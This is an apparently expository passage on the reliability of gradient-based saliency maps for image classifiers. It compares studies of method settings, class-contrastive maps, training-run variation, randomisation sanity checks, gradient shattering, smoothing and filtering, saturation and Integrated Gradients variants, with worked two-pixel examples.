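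Both scores measure plausibility. The benchmark also included a faithfulness test, which checks whether altering sets of pixels with more attribution changes the output more. Every combination of method and network scored between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57), so the benchmark doesn't establish which maps were more faithful.

Nishankar and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's max-sensitivity on a standard vision transformer was 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in a rerun on 100 images with their own code. They attribute the gap to differences in software and choice of layer. Reported stability for Grad-CAM can therefore vary widely even on the same network.

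### Different settings of one method

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen studied settings directly, using seven methods and 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Their four classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and "robust" versions of both, which were trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. All four classified every photograph correctly.

Some settings affect only how precisely a method estimates its target. For example, changing LIME's random seed often changed the map. Since the network and the question are the same, this variation is sampling error that comes from the method. SmoothGrad's number of noisy copies is another such setting, because more copies bring the result closer to the average that defines the method. Between 50 and 800 copies, individual pixel values still changed, but with little visible effect.

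Other settings change what the method measures. The sliding-patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records the effect on the class probability. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide against a plain background. With patches of 5, 17 or 29 pixels, the map was blank because no patch hid enough of the ball to affect the probability. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. Each map correctly shows the effect of covering a square of that size, but a user has to choose the size without knowing how large the relevant object is.

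This second kind of setting appeared to matter more. For LIME, changing the number of patches it divides the image into moved the insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability rises as one adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image. But Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole dataset before comparing them, which would largely cancel the seed's random effects on individual images. The comparison therefore probably understates how much a single user's map depends on the seed.

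Part of the variation came from the networks. The robust classifiers gave steadier maps for SmoothGrad and for Meaningful Perturbation, a method that uses gradients to search for the smallest blur that destroys the prediction. The improvement was not consistent for LIME or the sliding patch. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these classifiers are robust to small pixel changes but not to the removal of whole patches.

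Bansal and colleagues also found that cleaning up a map can hide differences between networks. The average SSIM between the plain gradient maps of ResNet-50 and its robust version was 0.239. When they used Guided Backpropagation for ResNet-50 and kept the plain gradient for the robust network, the similarity rose to 0.377. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. They warn that this could mislead users, since the two classifiers are different. SmoothGrad's averaging might instead bring out broad patterns that both networks use, and we can't tell which from image similarity alone.

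### Explaining one class or comparing several

Saliency maps usually explain a single class's score. This choice is also a setting, though people rarely treat it as one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025, revised February 2026) argue that this choice is a main reason why maps highlight irrelevant features along with important ones.

Suppose a classifier scores an image 5 for zebra, 3 for horse and 1 for bison, and the edge of some grass then adds 2 to each score. The scores become 7, 5 and 3, but the probabilities don't change. A saliency map of the zebra score still highlights the grass.

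In principle one could explain the probability instead. As Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, show, the gradient of the probability $p_c$ already contains a comparison with the other classes:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

When the network is nearly certain, $p_c$ is close to 1, so the sum nearly equals the first term and the gradient shrinks towards zero.

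Walter and colleagues make the comparison after computing the maps. An earlier version of their paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, sets out the calculation. For each class $c$ in a chosen set $K$, one computes an ordinary map $H_c$. At each pixel $p$, a softmax then gives the class a share $M_c$, and the final map $V_c$ keeps the attribution only where that share is clearly above an equal split:

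$$M_c(p)=\frac{e^{H_c(p)/t}}{\sum_{k\in K}e^{H_k(p)/t}},\qquad V_c(p)=H_c(p)\,M_c(p)\,\mathbf{1}\Big[M_c(p)-\tfrac{1}{|K|}>\tau\Big]$$

The temperature $t$ is 0.1 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.01. Here is the calculation for three pixels, with made-up attributions:

| Pixel | Zebra map | Horse map | Bison map | Zebra's share | Final zebra map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
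| Leg | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Grass edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

For the stripe, the share is $e^6/(e^6+e^2+e^2)=0.96$, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.58. The grass edge ranked above the leg in the original zebra map but is gone from the new one. The leg remains, even though the zebra and horse share it, because it still separates both from the bison. Subtracting the horse map from the zebra map would have removed the leg.

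This kind of comparison improved 18 attribution methods across 7 architectures by up to a factor of two on tests that include localisation. In the earlier version, which covers five methods, Walter and colleagues arranged photographs of four classes in a grid and measured how much of each class's attribution fell on the right photograph. With ResNet-50, the share rose from 0.35 to 0.89 for Guided Backpropagation, from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM. This test suits this kind of comparison unusually well, because the classes compared were exactly the four in the grid. On ordinary photographs from COCO, the average gain was only 0.04.

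The gains in faithfulness are less clear. In tests that start with a blurred image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, scores rose by at most 0.02 for ResNet-50 and stayed the same or fell, by up to 0.08, for a vision transformer. Walter and colleagues reply that such tests reward maps that cover a whole object, whereas theirs may highlight only the handle that separates a coffee mug from a beer glass. In their example of a picture with a zebra and a bison, removing the pixels that Guided Backpropagation assigned to the bison cut the probability of zebra from 1.00 to 0.01 or less, but removing the pixels assigned to the bison after the class comparison left it at 0.97.

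The variation here comes from the question. For the same network, "why zebra?" and "why zebra and not horse or bison?" have different answers, and the second answer also depends on which classes are compared. *CASE* (2025) builds a similar contrast between classes into Grad-CAM-type methods. If Walter and colleagues are right, asking the contrastive question would remove some of the attribution that people blame on distracting features, without any change to the network.

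### Different training runs

Training starts from random weights and goes through the photographs in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All 30 had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, but the saliency maps of two copies sometimes highlighted almost entirely different areas of the same photograph.

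To measure this, they computed the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 30 maps at every pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that changes from run to run is larger than the part that stays the same. The table gives the results for Imagenette. The SmoothGrad row is for Integrated Gradients maps averaged over noisy copies of the image.

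| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Across Imagenette and CIFAR-10, the plain gradient scored between 0.44 and 0.59. Thirty unrelated gradient maps would score about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, because they wouldn't cancel out perfectly when averaged. The plain gradient's scores correspond to a cosine similarity of very roughly 0.15 to 0.25 between the maps of two networks, where a similarity of 1 means the same pattern. Only Grad-CAM achieved a score above 1, though it scored 0.82 with VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

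Each of these gradients is exact for its own network, so the variation in the plain gradient comes from differences between the models. Starting every run from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, which suggests that the random order of training contributes too. In smaller experiments on pictures of clothing, maps were steadier in wider networks and less steady in deeper ones. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling, another nonlinear step, lowered the ratio sharply.

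Woerl and colleagues stress that the variation doesn't make the maps wrong, although some must be incomplete as accounts of the data. Several networks may have learned different cues that all work. Averaging the maps of 30 networks reduces the noise by a factor of about 5.5, enough to bring the signal-to-noise ratio above 1 for every method they tested. This suits a researcher who wants to know which tissue features go with a prognosis. It is less useful for checking the one classifier a hospital has installed, because the average map may describe none of the 30 networks.

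Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, tested SmoothGrad, which needs only one network. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps of the same test images. For the plain gradient, SSIM was 0.163 and the Jaccard overlap of the top 500 pixels was 0.061, or about 57 shared pixels, compared with about 5 expected by chance. SmoothGrad raised SSIM to 0.227 and roughly doubled the overlap to 0.122, or about 109 shared pixels, but nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differed.

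Smoothing also helped when the networks differed in training recipe, and usually when they differed in design. Between ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, for example, SSIM rose from 0.095 to 0.140. Smoothing improved Integrated Gradients in most of these comparisons too, but Woerl and colleagues found no gain from smoothing it on Imagenette. The two studies used different measures, and Woerl and colleagues computed their SmoothGrad figures on only 50 images.

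Ye and Farnia conclude that this stability comes with a loss of fidelity. As they added more noise, the SmoothGrad map moved further from the same network's plain gradient, and they proved an upper limit on this distance that grows in proportion to the noise level. However, they measure fidelity against the plain gradient, so the distance is an error only for someone who wants the gradient at that exact image.

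### Trained and random weights

Maps from two well-trained networks may legitimately differ, but a map should change if its network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random ones, block by block from the output layer down, and recomputing the maps after each step.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when the network was completely random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Their crisp outlines also resembled the output of an edge detector. This lack of variation is a fault of the method. The test is also evidence against judging maps by their appearance, since the plain gradient passed despite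 often being noisy, while some of the sharpest maps failed.

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks, the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. The two correlations differ because both methods multiply the slopes by the pixel values. For an image with the pixels (0, 0.9), slopes of (2, 1) give the map (0, 0.9), and random slopes of (−3, −1) give (0, −0.9). These maps look identical if the heatmap shows only absolute values. On a handwritten digit with a black background of zeros, almost any slopes will produce a map in the shape of the digit.

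In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that the maps changed for every tested method that leaves the backward pass unmodified. Infidelity rose markedly from the second or third randomised layer, but max-sensitivity, which measures stability, stayed almost the same. A method can therefore score well on stability even when the network has lost most of its training.

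Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is good, because the map only has to depend on the weights. A program that drew random specks using the weights as a seed would pass. Walter and colleagues also cite Binder and colleagues' objection that random weights tend to preserve the scale of a network's activations. They therefore use the test only to compare a method with its own modified version, not to rank different methods.

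Methods that compare classes do better when the test is used in that way. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that a version of gradient times input in which classes compete for each pixel responds much more to randomisation than the original. Walter and colleagues found the same for all five methods in their earlier version, with some of the largest improvements for Guided Backpropagation. Its maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass" were nearly identical before the comparison. Comparing classes probably removes much of the outline that the maps share and leaves their smaller differences, which depend more on the learned weights.

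## Mathematical analyses of abrupt gradients and saturation

Abrupt gradient changes and saturation can each make the gradient a poor guide to the classifier, even when the gradient is exact at the given image. Researchers have proposed remedies for both, and many of them make maps look cleaner, but a cleaner map doesn't mean that the remedy removed only noise.

### Slopes that jump while the score barely moves

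Consider a network with two pixels and two hidden units:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

The first unit measures the overall brightness of the pixels. The second measures the contrast between them and has five times the weight. At (1.01, 1) both units are active, so the score is 2.01 + 5 × 0.01 = 2.06 and the gradient is (1 + 5, 1 − 5) = (6, −4). At (0.99, 1) the contrast unit is inactive. The score drops only slightly, to 1.99, but the gradient changes to (1, 1).

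Each gradient is exact on its own side of the line $x_1=x_2$, but neither correctly predicts the effect of the step between the two images, which darkens the left pixel by 0.02. The gradient (6, −4) predicts a fall in the score of 0.12, and (1, 1) predicts a fall of 0.02. The actual fall is 0.07, because half the step lies on each side of the line. The two gradients differ by (5, −5), a distance of about 7.1, and any shorter step across the same line would change the gradient by just as much.

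In a deep network, every gate that flips changes all the paths that run through it. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed the cumulative effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). They compared the gradients of a randomly initialised ReLU network at two different inputs. With the usual scaling of the weights, each layer multiplies the correlation between the two gradients by twice the probability that a gate is open for both inputs. For two unrelated inputs, each gate is open half the time, and for both inputs a quarter of the time. The correlation therefore halves at every layer:

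$$\text{correlation after } L \text{ layers}=\frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001, and the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay considerably. With suitable normalisation, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

The halving applies to unrelated inputs. If the signals entering a layer differ by a small angle $\theta$, the same reasoning with Gaussian weights gives a factor of $1-\theta/\pi$, which is 0.97 for an angle of 0.1 radians. The gradients for two nearly identical photographs therefore keep much more of their correlation. The analysis also assumes random weights, and training may make the slopes more or less regular.

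Shattering is variation in the gradient from one image to the next, while specks are variation from one pixel to the next within a single map. Either can occur without the other, so shattered gradients explain instability well but explain noise only with an additional argument.

### What the curvature bound says

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound on how much a saliency map can change between inputs with the same class score. Such inputs lie on a contour of the score. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so the map can change quickly only where the contour bends sharply. In the two-pixel example, the contour has a corner at the line $x_1=x_2$, and the direction of the gradient turns by about 79 degrees there.

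For the gradient scaled to length 1, $n(x)=\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, and two images $p$ and $q$ on the same contour surface, the bound is

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,q)$$

Here $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest route between the images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ comes from the activation function. The proof assumes that the network uses softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

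$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$$

A larger $\beta$ makes softplus bend more sharply, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The proof also assumes that the part of the surface near $p$ is connected and that the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum there.

These assumptions make the bound uninformative for actual ReLU networks, where the right-hand side is infinite, and in saturated regions, where the gradient's length approaches zero. Because it's an upper bound, strong curvature allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. The bound suggests reducing $\beta$ to round off the corners, but it doesn't show whether the corners were useful to the classifier.

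### SmoothGrad explains a smoothed model

SmoothGrad rounds off corners by averaging. Define a new model $f_\sigma$ whose score is the average score of the original over noisy copies of the image:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

For a ReLU network one can take the derivative inside the average, because the score is continuous, its slopes are bounded, and the slopes are undefined only on the boundaries where gates switch. This gives

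$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, give the standard consequences: the smoothed model has derivatives of every order, it approaches the original as the noise shrinks, and its gradient can change no faster than a rate proportional to $L_f/\sigma$, where $L_f$ is the steepest slope of the original. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ therefore halves the limit on how fast the saliency map can change.

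In the two-pixel example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, which gives the contrast $x_1-x_2$ a standard deviation of about 0.141. The contrast gate is then open in $\Phi(0.01/0.141)$, or 52.8%, of the noisy copies at (1.01, 1) and in 47.2% at (0.99, 1), where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The averaged gradients are (3.64, −1.64) and (3.36, −1.36), so averaging reduces the distance between the gradients from 7.1 to 0.4.

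These figures are for infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, random sampling alone would shift each slope by about 0.35, more than the remaining difference between the two maps.

SmoothGrad no longer gives the gradient of the smoothed model if one takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, as some versions do. At (1.01, 1) the right pixel's slope is −4 in 52.8% of the copies and 1 in the rest, so the average is −1.64, but the average of the absolute values is 2.58. If the score instead zigzags with slopes of +10 and −10, the smoothed model is nearly flat, so SmoothGrad gives about 0, while the absolute-value version gives 10. Taking absolute values or squaring the slopes before averaging prevents opposite slopes from cancelling, so the result measures how steep the original model is nearby.

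Whether the raw or the smoothed gradient is better depends on whether the classifier's small, rapid fluctuations matter to the user. The smoothed gradient correctly explains the smoothed model, but that model is a different function from the deployed classifier.

### Softer gates in the backward pass

Semantic Pullbacks aim for a similar local average without running many noisy copies. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, leave the forward pass unchanged, so the classifier makes the same predictions. In the backward pass they replace the ReLU's on/off gate with a gradual one:

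$$\mathbf{1}[z>0]\quad\longrightarrow\quad\Phi(z/\tau)$$

A unit whose input $z$ is just below zero now passes back almost half of the signal instead of none. The temperature $\tau$ controls how gradual the gate is, and the method gave stable results for $\tau$ between 0.3 and 1.0.

The formula models the neighbourhood by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to a gate's input $z$, so $\Phi(z/\tau)$ is the fraction of the time that the gate is open. With $\tau=0.3$, the two gradients in the example become about (3.57, −1.57) and (3.43, −1.43). With $\tau=0.141$, they would match the SmoothGrad values exactly, because this network has only one layer of gates.

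The two methods differ in deeper networks because Satkiewicz and colleagues assume that gates vary independently. If two successive gates always open and shut together, and each is open half the time, then a path through both is also open half the time, but multiplying the two soft gates gives a quarter. Semantic Pullbacks therefore approximate the local average, with an accuracy that depends on how strongly the gates are correlated.

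Satkiewicz and colleagues also use an example in which a gate makes part of a saliency map vanish. In a two-pixel version, the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with $x_1$ large. If $x_2$ is slightly positive, the two units' contributions to the gradient at $x_2$ cancel, and the gradient is (1, 0). If $x_2$ is slightly negative, the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1). A soft gate gives about (1, 0.5) in both cases.

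The table shows the method's results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette. Max-sensitivity is relative here, so it divides the change in the map by the map's size. Faithfulness correlation measures whether hiding pixels with more attribution changes the score more.

| Method | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation | Relative max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Pullback (soft gates) | 65 | 0.101 | 0.157 |
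| Plain gradient | 598 | 0.015 | 1.120 |
| Gradient times input | 423 | −0.008 | 1.143 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 263,000 | 0.039 | 0.271 |

The sevenfold drop in relative max-sensitivity is strong evidence that hard gates contribute to instability, since the trained network was the same. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Infidelity depends on the scale of the map, so smaller values alone can improve the score. A comparison with an all-zero map would have helped to rule this out. The correlation doesn't depend on scale, but 0.101 is still low. SmoothGrad, the most obvious alternative, wasn't among the methods compared.

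Soft gates gave no further benefit in a vision transformer, where Satkiewicz and colleagues point out that attention already directs information smoothly. But smooth functions can have erratic gradients too. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer of a transformer as an input-dependent matrix $L(X)$ applied to the input $X$, plus a bias. The product rule then splits the layer's derivative into two parts:

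$$D F=L(X)+\big(D L(X)\big)X$$

The first part is the transformation that the layer applies to this image. The second reflects how that transformation would change if the image changed. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by $1+0.01\sin(1000x)$. The multiplier stays within 1% of 1, but near $x=1$ the derivative swings between about −9 and 11, almost entirely because of the second part. In a ReLU network, the second part is zero except where a gate switches.

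DAVE drops the second part and averages the first over small rotations and added noise. The resulting map shows how the network combines the pixels under its current pattern of attention. It leaves out any effect a pixel has by changing that pattern, which may be the pixel's main effect in some images.

### Filtering out fine detail

A low-pass filter, applied after the gradient is computed, splits it into patterns of different spatial frequency, from broad gradations to pixel-by-pixel alternation, and removes those above a cut-off. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, call their version FORGrad. For each combination of network and attribution method, they choose the cut-off that gives the highest average faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, then test it on 1,280 others.

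They argue for filtering partly because they attribute the fine detail to max-pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the position that held the largest value receives the whole gradient and the others receive nothing. For a gradient of 1 and a 2 by 2 window, max-pooling gives one position 1 and the other three 0, whereas average pooling would give each 0.25. Repeated across the image, this produces a checkerboard pattern.

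In ResNet-50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling produced clearly different spectra. Muzellec and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-16. This is good evidence that some of the fine structure comes from the architecture rather than from learned patterns. The gradient is still exact, because very small changes affect the output of max-pooling only through the largest value.

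Muzellec and colleagues also argue that the high frequencies carry no information. They used the gradient to predict how changing an image would affect the network's output, and found that filtering out the gradient's high frequencies made the predictions only slightly worse. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise made them much worse. But the result depends on which change to the image is being predicted. If the change is smooth, a fine checkerboard pattern in the gradient adds almost nothing to the prediction, so the test can't show whether the network responds to checkerboards.

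The next table gives their main results for ResNet-50. The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The deletion score is the average class probability as one deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the original image. The fidelity score is the correlation between the total attribution of random sets of pixels and the fall in the network's output when those pixels are hidden.

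| Method | Faithfulness: original | Faithfulness: filtered | Fidelity: original | Fidelity: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

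Filtered SmoothGrad scored higher on faithfulness than Sobol (0.34), a gradient-free method that took about 12 times as long. The fidelity scores hardly changed, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to a bias in the fidelity score that gives higher values to random maps with more fine detail.

The faithfulness score may have the opposite bias. A blurred map gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so the test deletes whole patches, which probably damages an object more than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. FORGrad also chooses its cut-off to maximise this score. Choosing it on separate images guards against overfitting to particular photographs, but any bias in the score would remain.

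VarGrad's result is hard to reconcile with the view that local gradient fluctuations are noise. VarGrad discards the average gradient and keeps only how much the gradient fluctuates, yet without any filter it scored 0.36, compared with 0.23 for SmoothGrad. The places where the gradient changes most therefore seem to carry some information about which pixels the network uses.

The two-pixel example shows how a filter can remove a real feature. For two pixels, the low-frequency part of a map is the average and the high-frequency part is the difference:

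$$(6,-4)=1\cdot(1,1)+5\cdot(1,-1)$$

Filtering out the difference turns (6, −4) into (1, 1), which is also the gradient on the other side of the gate, so the filtered maps are perfectly smooth and stable. However, they no longer show that the network gives contrast five times the weight of brightness.

### The trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take nearly the opposite view from Muzellec and colleagues. They argue that fine detail in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on fine detail, so a method that removes that detail from the gradient explains a substitute model.

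Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest a possible link between abrupt slopes and specks. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. They show that, when inputs are strongly correlated in this way, sharp changes in the network's output as pixel values vary correspond to high spatial frequencies in its gradient. The result concerns only the highest frequencies. The proof approximates the image as continuous and linear around a single sharp change, and the wider argument relies on theory for infinitely wide networks, so the link is plausible but unproven for real classifiers.

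They summarise a map's fine detail by its expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int\omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

$S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$, so a map dominated by pixel-by-pixel variation has a high EF. EF is computed from the pixels' ranks, so the map's overall scale doesn't affect it.

Researchers tested the theory by training otherwise identical networks with softplus in place of ReLU. On three datasets, sharper activations gave gradients with a higher expected frequency on average. Depth had little effect on how quickly the spectrum fell off at high frequencies. This may count against shattering as the main source of specks, since one might then expect more fine detail in deeper networks.

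The "explanation gap" measures the faithfulness side of the trade-off. It is the squared distance between the network's gradient and the smoother substitute's gradient, summed over the training data. Since the substitute is usually implicit, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap as the absolute difference in EF between a method's map and the plain gradient. The table gives both quantities, multiplied by 10,000, for a convolutional network on Imagenette.

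| Method | ReLU network: EF | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network: EF | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad removed about a quarter of the ReLU network's expected frequency but introduced a gap. The softplus network's gradient was much smoother to begin with, and using that gradient as the explanation creates no gap. The trade-off therefore applies to explanations of a fixed network, and changing the network can avoid it.

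However, the estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness, because two completely different maps can have the same expected frequency. Guided Backpropagation has a gap of 0.000 on the softplus network, although its rule differs from the gradient and its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. The gap also compares a map only with the plain gradient, which is the wrong standard for someone who wants to know the effect of larger changes.

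Expected frequency isn't quite a measure of noise either, because crisp outlines also contain high frequencies. Guided Backpropagation maps usually look much cleaner than plain gradient maps, but on a standard ResNet-50 they scored higher, at 0.294 compared with 0.263.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as faithful. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the distance from the exact gradient, while Muzellec and colleagues measure the effect of removing many pixels. A filter can easily do worse by the first standard and better by the second. Max-pooling produces some fine structure even in untrained networks, and other fine structure may come from patterns that the trained network uses, but one can't distinguish these two sources by frequency alone.

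### Saturation

Abrupt slopes give a map too much variation. Saturation takes signal away, as in the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the gradient is 0 at $x=2$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 adds up the slopes along the way. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is

$$(2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2\times\tfrac12=1$$

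This equals the full change in the score, as completeness requires. The plain gradient violates what Sarpong and Commey list as sensitivity, the rule that a feature that changes the prediction must receive some attribution.

SmoothGrad helps little here. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the sloping part of the function is five standard deviations away from $x=2$, so almost no noisy copies reach it and the average gradient is still practically zero. With noise of standard deviation 1, about 16% of copies reach it, and the attribution rises to 0.16. Averaging over a small neighbourhood can smooth out a sudden jump in the slope, but it can't pick up a slope that lies outside that neighbourhood.

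Saturation can make unimportant pixels look important. Add a second pixel with a tiny effect:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1)+0.01\,x_2$$

At (2, 1) the score is 1.01, and nearly all of it comes from the first pixel, but the gradient is (0, 0.01). Heatmaps usually rescale the largest value to full brightness, so the second pixel would be bright and the first would be dark. Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (1, 0.01).

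Saturation explains why an object might be missing from a saliency map, but not why the remaining attribution is scattered over the image, since the small gradients could also form a smooth patch. The scatter requires a second cause, such as max-pooling or gates that switch abruptly.

When a classifier is nearly certain, the gradient of the class probability shrinks, which is a related kind of saturation. With two classes, this gradient contains a factor $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.0001 at $p=0.9999$. But the factor scales every pixel's gradient equally and disappears when the heatmap is rescaled, so high confidence alone can't make a clean map noisy.

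Integrating gradients does not fix abrupt changes in slope either. In the two-pixel contrast network, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1) stays on one side of the line $x_1=x_2$, so Integrated Gradients uses the same slopes as the plain gradient and gives (6.06, −4). For the image (0.99, 1), the path stays on the other side and the result is (0.99, 1). Integrated Gradients also uses the plain gradient's slopes in any ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero, because scaling the whole image up or down does not switch any ReLU on or off.

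### Noise collected along the integration path

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path of images, many of which don't resemble photographs. Myana and colleagues tracked the network's output along this path for 100 ImageNet photographs, using 200 steps from a black image. On average, the output was nearly flat at first, then rose quickly and leveled off. The flat stretches contribute little to the total change in output but can contribute a lot to the attributions of individual pixels.

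Suppose an image has two pixels, and both increase by 0.1 during one step of Integrated Gradients, where the gradient is (3, −3). The score doesn't change, because 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, but the method still adds 0.3 to the first pixel's attribution and subtracts 0.3 from the second's. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the sum of the attributions. Over many steps, such contributions may cancel, or they may leave specks in the saliency map.

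Guided Integrated Gradients changes the integration path to avoid regions where the gradient is large. At each step, it moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Myana and colleagues object that large gradients can also carry information, so the method may discard signal along with noise.

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) keeps the straight path but changes how it divides the credit. It takes the change in the score during a step, $\delta f$, and shares it out in proportion to the squared slopes $g_i^2$:

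$$\phi_i=\sum_{\text{steps}}\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,\delta f$$

In the step above, $\delta f$ is zero, so neither pixel receives any attribution. A step on a plateau can no longer create large attributions that cancel each other.

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method that Myana and colleagues propose, replaces the shares with a softmax:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\text{steps}}\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\,\delta f$$

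They derive this formula by looking for the most even division of credit that still gives enough weight to pixels with steep slopes. For slopes of (3, −3, 0) and their usual setting of $\tau=3$, ERIG's shares are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, close to IDGI's 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the slopes are ten times smaller, IDGI's shares stay the same, but ERIG's become 0.337, 0.337 and 0.327. ERIG therefore divides credit almost evenly when all the slopes are small.

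This evenness makes the map more stable. Myana and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the map can change, and the part of that limit due to changing shares is proportional to $1/\tau$. The proof requires a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, so for ReLU networks it applies only to a smoothed version of the model. As $\tau$ grows without limit, all pixels approach the same attribution, which makes the map useless.

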